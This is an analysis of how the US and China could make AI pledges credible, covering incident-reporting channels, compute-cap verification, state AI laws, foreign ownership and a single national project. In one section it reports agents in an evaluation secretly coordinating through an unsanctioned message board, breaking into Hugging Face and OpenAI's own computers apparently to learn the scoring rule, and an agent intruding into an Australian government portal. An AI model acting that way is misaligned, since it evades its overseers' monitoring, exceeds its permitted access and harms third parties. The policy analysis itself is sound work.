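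Low ambition would produce the same pattern, however, and the record has much more direct evidence for it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent's plan for the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Washington also kept chip export controls off the agenda, which removed the concession Beijing most wanted in exchange for any limit. The administration had rejected licensing at home in June, so it was unlikely to offer Beijing a limit that would require it.

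Xi has asked for more than Trump has, but only in general terms. China's leaders and state media had at first dismissed American calls to pace AI development as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Beijing could make its companies obey a limit more easily than Washington could. If a lack of control over companies were all that held governments back, one would expect Beijing to propose specific limits, but it has not done so publicly.

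The absence of certain promises helps distinguish the two explanations. A government avoiding the dilemma could still promise to limit its own conduct by giving up something valuable, such as using its companies' models to break into the other country's power grids or banks. Such a promise requires no control over companies, and a rival that believed it would think hostile use less likely. Obama and Xi made roughly this type of promise about commercial hacking in 2015, but neither government has made one about AI. The May announcement also counts against the dilemma as an explanation, because officials afraid of showing their control over companies would hardly have begun with the plan that required the most control.

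Low ambition is therefore the better explanation so far, although the difficulty of making credible pledges probably plays some part on the American side. Washington has no statute to enforce a training limit, and negotiators do not like to offer what they cannot deliver. Nothing in the public record suggests that either government held back from a promise for fear of appearing to have too much control over its companies. The governments may not have come close enough to a binding limit for that fear to matter. The R Street Institute has advised Washington to talk but sign nothing binding, and what has happened fits that advice without any need to consider state control of companies.

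### The incident channel and the Hugging Face break-in

The incident channel is the only confirmed promise that depends on companies, because a government can only report incidents it knows about. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

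If the channel had existed in July, Washington could have used it only after OpenAI or Hugging Face reported the incident, and no federal law clearly required either to do so. A 2022 law will require some victims of cyber incidents in critical infrastructure sectors to report them within 72 hours, but the responsible agency missed its 2025 deadline to finish the rules. Biden's requirement that developers report safety tests might have given officials an earlier warning of what the agents could do, but Trump had revoked it.

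A California law came closest. Since January 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can act. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none. One category that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behavior.

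Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The agents were being tested on hacking, not on deceiving OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply, and a hidden message board looks like a way around monitoring. OpenAI could reply that agents looking for a scoring rule did not make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI says five agents ran commands on its own research computers on July 19. If it discovered this the same day and accepted that it had to report, its deadline was August 3. California may pass a report on to the federal government but does not have to.

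Under the law, then, Washington might have learned of the break-in after two weeks, at a state official's discretion, or not at all. In practice, one of the companies would probably have called sooner, since Hugging Face had good reason to ask the FBI for help and OpenAI sells to the Pentagon. New York's law will shorten the deadline to 72 hours from January 2027, but those reports will also go to the state. The federal task force that challenges state AI laws could also challenge the only laws that require such reports.

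Washington would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. One American company's agents had attacked another American company, but Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, and agents that could enter its servers might have altered those files. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents. It requires a state to notify others of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border with consequences for safety, even when a private company runs the plant. The AI channel has no comparable rule. If it covers only threats to national security, an American official could have decided in good conscience that Beijing did not need to know.

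A break-in abroad would leave less room for discretion. One had already happened in June, when an OpenAI agent collecting health data got into an Australian government portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologized publicly on September 28. Australia is a U.S. ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington was behind the intrusion, but Beijing would have had plenty of reason to suspect it if the portal had been Chinese.

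Suppose Chinese engineers find American AI agents inside a Chinese network, and Beijing thinks it equally likely that the agents escaped from a company's test or that Washington sent them. Beijing expects Washington to warn it about 90 percent of the escapes Washington knows of, and to send a false warning as cover in 20 percent of deliberate operations. The table gives Beijing's estimates if American companies report all their escapes to Washington and if they report only half. The numbers are again invented.

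| What Washington hears from companies | After a warning, chance that the agents escaped | After silence, chance that Washington sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Every escape | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Half of escapes | 0.69 | 0.59 |

When AI companies report reliably to their own government, its warnings are more believable and its silence is more suspicious. When reporting is patchy, Washington can plausibly say that it did not know, which is another case of Putnam's involuntary defection, and Beijing learns less from the channel whether or not Washington uses it. A duty to report makes the channel more informative without adding much to the government's power to restrain or conscript companies.

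If Beijing believes that American companies do what Washington wants, it may start by assuming a 70 percent chance that Washington sent the agents. Even with perfect reporting, a warning would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an escape to only 66 percent. Bessent did not help when he spoke of each side sending warnings about incidents involving "its" models, as EconoTimes paraphrased him, because this implied that OpenAI's models are America's. Beijing would also want to know whether OpenAI had told Washington everything and whether Washington had left anything out. METR's investigation would have been more useful to Beijing than a message from the Treasury because METR works for neither government, although it is an American organization and published weeks after the event.

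### The same break-in from Hangzhou

Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration put into force in November 2025, an ordinary network operator in China must report a sufficiently serious incident to the authorities within four hours. These rules have the same gap as the American ones, because they are written for the network that suffers the harm. If agents that Alibaba was testing broke into GitHub, the American site where programmers store code, Alibaba would have to report damage to its own systems, but the rules do not clearly cover the attack on GitHub.

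Alibaba would probably tell Beijing anyway, since few Chinese companies will have forgotten that regulators punished its cloud division for being slow to report the Log4j flaw to them. The most likely obstacle is at the local level, where officials in a city that subsidizes an AI company might prefer to settle the matter quietly, as might managers who fear losing approval for their next model.

Most American officials assume that Beijing can find out whatever it wants from Alibaba, so they would see a slow Chinese warning as concealment. They would suspect a cover-up if the warning took two weeks, even though an American warning that took as long would meet California's 15-day deadline.

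Even a fast warning would raise suspicion. If the agents entered GitHub through an unknown software flaw, Alibaba would know about the flaw before GitHub did. Chinese companies must report such flaws to the industry ministry, and *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how those reports reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs its own hackers. By reporting the flaw, Alibaba would give Chinese intelligence a new way into American systems, perhaps days before anyone warned the Americans. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so Beijing could raise the same objection if OpenAI reported a flaw to Washington. But since Log4j, Alibaba probably feels that it can't choose whom to tell first, as OpenAI can.

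## Proposals for making pledges credible without making companies weapons

Any measure that makes AI companies answer to a government could also help its spies, as China's requirement that companies report software flaws does. A good proposal would strengthen a government's power to restrain its companies, or make that power less necessary, ideally without strengthening its power to conscript them. Under the beliefs assumed so far, a new power to restrain makes a government look more dangerous only if more than a quarter of it carries over into the power to conscript.

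### How inspectors could check one rule

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns large training runs, because these runs need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Washington and Beijing could, for example, agree that no company will use more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train a model, the threshold at which California's AI law begins to apply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check compliance with such a cap.

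Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Each government would declare its data centers, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would also have to track new chips from the factory. This is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, but inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

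The inspectors could then set aside data centers too small to matter. This is hard because several sites can share one training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government trying to cheat could spread a run over groups of about 5,000 chips.

In each remaining data center, the operator would keep a log of every job the chips ran. The inspectors would receive only a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. They would then pick entries at random and rerun the work they describe on separate computers that both governments trust. A company hiding a banned run would have to describe it as many smaller, permitted jobs. If 300 entries were false and the inspectors reran one entry in a hundred, they would have about a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of the false ones (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

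Next, the inspectors would add up the chip-hours. A data center with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verified log accounts for 95 percent of them, 2.16 million remain unexplained. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at half its top speed, so the missing hours could hide a run of about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the cap. The same gap would be too large for a stricter limit. The US-China agreement drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the missing hours would be enough for nearly eight runs of that size.

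A size cap is only a rough substitute for a promise about what models can do, such as break into computer networks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that once inspectors know which model, data and code a company used, they can run agreed tests on them. The tests could take place inside hardware that runs only software both sides have approved and releases only the result.

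None of these steps would catch a data center that a government never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) expect detection of such sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models require less computing power. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. But 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, and 10²⁴ in little more than a day. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. It attributes another 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to a company. If one percent of those were hidden, and each were as fast as an H100, they could reach the cap of 10²⁶ in three and a half months. Epoch AI used public sources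 and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

### Which checks are ready

The checks that governments could use now are mostly intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It rates a newer method, in which a chip answers signals from servers whose locations both sides know, as not invasive at all. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less. This could show that a chip exported to Singapore was still in the region, but not what it was being used for.

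Engineers have designed most of the subtler tools but not built them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would sit on a data center's cables and record the traffic in a way both sides could trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. For example, software can already recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to fool it.

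| Check | Readiness | What the host gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Ready | Foreigners enter the building |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Nearly ready, but of unknown effectiveness | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets |
| Locating chips by signal delay | New | The chip's rough location |
| Taps on data center cables | Design stage | Traffic passes through a device that the rival helped to vet |
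| Rerunning logged work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Samples of code and data, inside sealed machines |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips | About five to eight years from wide use | Some existing chips may need replacing |

Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so two determined governments could start soon. They also think engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the devices and expect that governments could get around them until research makes substantial progress.

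Some of these tools would also give a government new power over its companies. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a remote kill switch for chips. A government with sole control of the switch could threaten to use it on a company that refused to help the army. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a tool, which would remove most of that leverage. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, where the chips would be easier to inspect but also easier for the host government to seize.

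A cap on computing power also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore considers how to check a ban on some of the research. About half of the innovations behind two leading models from 2024 needed fewer than eight H100s, and inspectors could not reliably find so few chips. The paper's 28 methods include monitoring software on researchers' computers, reviews of papers before publication and lie detector tests. Both governments already know many of their leading researchers, but a permanent system for watching them would make them much easier to draft, and would help conscription more than any other way of checking a pledge.

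### What a clean inspection would prove

Verification makes a pledge's credibility depend less on how much control a rival thinks the government has. With the original beliefs, a pledge has a credibility of 0.35 if perceived control is 0.3, and 0.65 if it is 0.9. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations and find none in a year. The rival should then put the chance that the promise held that year at 0.84 if perceived control is 0.3, and 0.95 if it is 0.9, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.11.

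However, inspectors can't make companies obey. Before the year began, the government with weak control had a 42 percent chance of a clean report, compared with 69 percent for the government with stronger control. A sincere government that doubts its companies will comply may therefore prefer to keep inspectors out, since they would probably expose a violation it did not want and could not prevent. Verification and a narrow power to restrain companies work better together than either does alone.

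Governments would also need the power to open private data centers to inspectors. They already have a similar power over chemical plants, and American law provides for warrants to inspect them. For data centers, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge accepted by the host country. He also suggests permanent auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Neither arrangement would require a company to work for its government.

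### Secrets in the same building

Inspectors inevitably learn things they did not come to find out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to be sure it does not. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites.

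A state must be open enough to its rival that the risk of being caught deters it from cheating. This minimum is higher if the state could arm quickly, if new weapons would give it a large advantage, or if those weapons look like civilian goods. But openness also shows the rival where the state is weak, and above some maximum, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

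Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships because spies could count them without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman's cases differ widely in period, weapons and states, which suggests that the problem is common. However, Iraq and the United States also had other reasons for distrust.

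The model is discouraging when applied to AI. A company can start a training run faster than a shipyard can start a battleship, so inspectors would need to see a lot. They would also be close to model weights, which are unusually easy to steal. A spy who copies the weights can run the AI model on rented computers, whereas one who learns a chemical recipe still needs a factory.

Research on dual-use (civilian and military) technology supports this pessimism. Researchers classify technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technologies are integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated, so governments accepted inspectors who would learn little else about their armies. Military and civilian satellites also became hard to tell apart, and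 satellites became widely used. When Washington and Moscow discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the talks failed. Most AI, like satellites, is widely used and has military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less risky where civilian companies own the sites and play no part in security, because fewer military secrets are kept near what inspectors need to see. Conscription therefore weakens a pledge both by making companies more threatening and by giving their government a reason to keep inspectors out of their data centers. The Pentagon's eight agreements for its classified networks make inspections riskier for the United States, though classified work mostly runs on separate machines. A rule that kept military work out of the data centers where companies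 train new models would help both sides. It would be less convenient for the armed forces, but they could still use finished models.

How much openness a deal needs also depends on how governments see the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) would be so dangerous that imperfect checks would suffice. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to it, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. The pledge with a credibility of 0.35 would meet that threshold.

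The result depends heavily on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the rival's pledge would need a credibility of at least 0.5. A credibility of 0.35 would then be too low and 0.65 high enough, so control over companies would decide whether the pledge worked. American officials who say they must preserve their country's lead probably see the race as closer to this second case. Most of them do not share Katzke and Futerman's assumption that racing would be disastrous for the winner too.

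Governments could avoid the problem of secrets by pledging to limit what they do with AI, for instance by not attacking each other's banks. Victims can see the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's data center. But they find out only after the damage, and a skilled attacker can make it hard to say who was responsible.

### Laws that a rival can read

Washington would need a statute to enforce a cap, and the closest existing laws are state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 also requires incident reports. In California, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, and a court can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. In New York, the fine for a first violation can also reach $1 million.

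These laws let a court enforce what was a voluntary promise, which raises the companies' own restraint in the model. A Chinese official can read the frameworks, the laws and any judgment online. The laws add almost nothing to Washington's power to conscript the companies. Weingast's federalism helps here because the government that supervises the companies isn't the one Beijing fears, as California has no agency that breaks into foreign networks.

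But the laws are weak restraints. Both apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. California's law also lets a company loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. States also cannot make treaties with Beijing, and the federal government may yet get courts to strike the state laws down.

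A narrow federal licensing law, with published limits and appeals to a court, could do more. It should also bar the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from using the licensing office's information, which would include details of every leading American model. Congress can lift such a bar, as it did in 1942 when it suspended the legal confidentiality of census answers for the war. The next year, the Census Bureau gave Treasury officials the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

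A statute would at least bind the next president more firmly than an executive order does. Changes of leadership can end agreements, but they may also help produce them. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that the uncertainty these changes create can make arms control between adversaries possible.

A similar law would reassure Americans much less if China passed it. China already has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). But it has no regulator or court that could refuse the Communist Party, which leads the internet regulator, the judges and the security services. If a law forbade the regulator to share a company's model with the Ministry of State Security, both bodies would still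 take instructions from the same leaders, and no outsider could tell whether they were obeying the law.

Chinese law can still strengthen Beijing's power to enforce restraint, especially against local officials. In the mid-2010s, officials in industrial provinces such as Hebei under-reported pollution to protect their factories until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Similar teams could stop a city from hiding an oversized training run at a company it subsidizes. They would make Beijing's pledge more credible but also give Beijing more direct access to the company.

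Foreign inspectors could partly make up for China's lack of independent oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects some Chinese civilian nuclear sites, even though China's own nuclear regulators work inside party-led ministries. Americans can believe the agency's measurements without trusting those ministries. Inspections are therefore more useful than statutes for making China's pledges credible, but the United States needs a statute before it can promise much that inspectors could check.

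### Foreign shareholders

Another approach is to make companies harder to seize. Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that companies developing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans in all areas, should sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival governments could also buy shares, with each country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The host government could still block unsafe products and halt the development of more advanced models. But it would promise not to nationalize a company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

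Bostrom mainly wants to spread the profits and influence of AI more widely and reassure investors, rather than enforce a treaty. But his proposal fits the test unusually well, because the host state keeps its power to restrain AI companies and gives up part of its power to conscript them.

Bostrom adds practical barriers because promises alone would not make this credible. Companies could keep some data centers and intellectual property abroad, where their home government could not seize them. They could also give foreign governments a share in an off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a digital key, and a company's data centers would run only while at least four of them kept sending approval. Any six countries could then stop the machines by withholding approval, but Beijing could not do so alone.

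These barriers would prevent seizure, but companies could still sell the government access to their models. The Pentagon obtained most of the models on its classified networks by signing contracts with willing companies. Bostrom expects a host government to want full access to the best models, and compares AI companies to defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which are privately owned but serve the state. Foreign shareholders could object, but founders could outvote them if, as Bostrom also suggests, founders held shares with 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 percent of the shares on those terms and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would cast 91 percent of the votes, and a country with 20 percent of the shares would cast less than 2 percent.

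Both governments have also been restricting investment between the two countries. After its long effort to take TikTok away from ByteDance, Washington is unlikely to welcome Chinese state funds as part-owners of OpenAI. Bostrom concedes that foreign ownership would not persuade rivals to abandon their own projects, and hopes only that it would make the race somewhat less urgent. Storing model weights in more countries would also make them easier to steal, which raises private danger.

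The proposal works worst in an emergency. American courts can sometimes restrain a president even then. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but those mills had American owners. In the First World War, the US government seized the American business of the German company Bayer and sold it at auction. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. If Chinese funds owned part of OpenAI, they would most need protection during a war with China, when Washington would be least willing to give it.

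Suppose Washington's powers to restrain and to conscript AI companies are both 0.9, so that Beijing sees a threat of 0.37. New legal barriers cut the power to conscript to 0.3 in normal times but fail in a crisis, and Beijing expects four-fifths of any hostile use to come in a crisis. The power to conscript then averages 0.78 (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9), so the threat falls only to 0.32. If the barriers always held, the threat would fall to 0.13. Foreign-held keys might survive a crisis better than a law would, at least until engineers replaced the hardware. But a president would have to let foreign governments switch off American AI in wartime, and it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to such an arrangement.

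### Rules that each side adopts for its own reasons

In July 2026, Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested a more modest course that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it fears accidents and misuse at home. The two would talk about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. They would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

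Sheehan thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic and unnecessary. An American official can't verify a Chinese claim to take a risk seriously, but she can usually tell from a technical discussion whether the other side has thought hard about it. Such talks carry some danger, because a method for testing a model can also help improve it. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a rival's model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He would not let Beijing trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because he doubts a government would do safety work properly if it saw the work as a concession.

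In the model, this approach raises good faith, because a government is more likely to keep a rule that it wanted anyway. If good faith rose from 0.7 to 0.9, credibility would rise from 0.65 to 0.83 for a government with perceived control of 0.9, but only from 0.35 to 0.41 for one with 0.3. Self-interest therefore raises Beijing's credibility more than Washington's, because the main doubt about Washington is whether companies would obey it.

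Parallel rules also do not require either government to take new powers over its companies for the other's sake. However, each government designs its rules without considering how they look from abroad. Beijing adopted the duty to report software flaws for its own reasons, but Americans have good cause to fear it. The talks Sheehan recommends could address such side effects, for instance by having each side explain who sees the results of its model tests and whether its intelligence agencies do.

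China has gone further than the United States, since it requires tests before release and Washington only invites them. Both governments lose if criminals use AI to rob banks, so each has reason to prevent this whatever the other does. Each has less reason to limit its most capable models alone if it thinks it would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Sheehan accepts that parallel rules may not be enough if the technology becomes more dangerous.

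### A single government project

Some Americans instead want to merge the leading companies into one national project, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. This would give Washington nearly complete control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note with tentative conclusions, suggests that China might respond by speeding up its own work, merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the project's model, or obstructing the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips.

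In the model, five independent American companies produced a credibility of 0.36 and a threat of 0.40, because a pledge needed all five to obey while hostile use needed only one willing company. If a single project replaced them and obeyed Washington with probability 0.95, whether the order was to stop or to attack, then with the same beliefs credibility would rise to about 0.68 and the threat would fall slightly, to 0.39. A merger would make Washington much better able to restrain AI companies but add little to its power to conscript them, because it can already find a willing one.

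But Beijing's beliefs would change. Forethought points out that a project created to beat China would make it politically harder for Washington to pause, even with a large lead. If Beijing's estimate of American good faith fell from 0.7 to 0.4, credibility would be 0.39, hardly better than with five companies. If Beijing also raised its estimate of hostile use from 0.4 to 0.6, the threat would be about 0.58. Forethought leans against a single project mainly because it fears the project would concentrate so much power that a small group could seize control of the United States.

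If a separate government project did all the dangerous work in one facility, a rival might stop worrying about ordinary AI companies. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but one of their claims supports this possibility. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but argue that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. The project would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded.

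The claim is weaker than it looks because companies also build enormous data centers for paying customers, and several of them openly aim to create superintelligence. In satellite images, a data center for their next commercial model would look much like one for a government project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that a project could become harder to detect if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. A government project would also need chips and researchers that the companies now have, so Washington would have to conscript the best companies before it could reassure Beijing that the rest were harmless.
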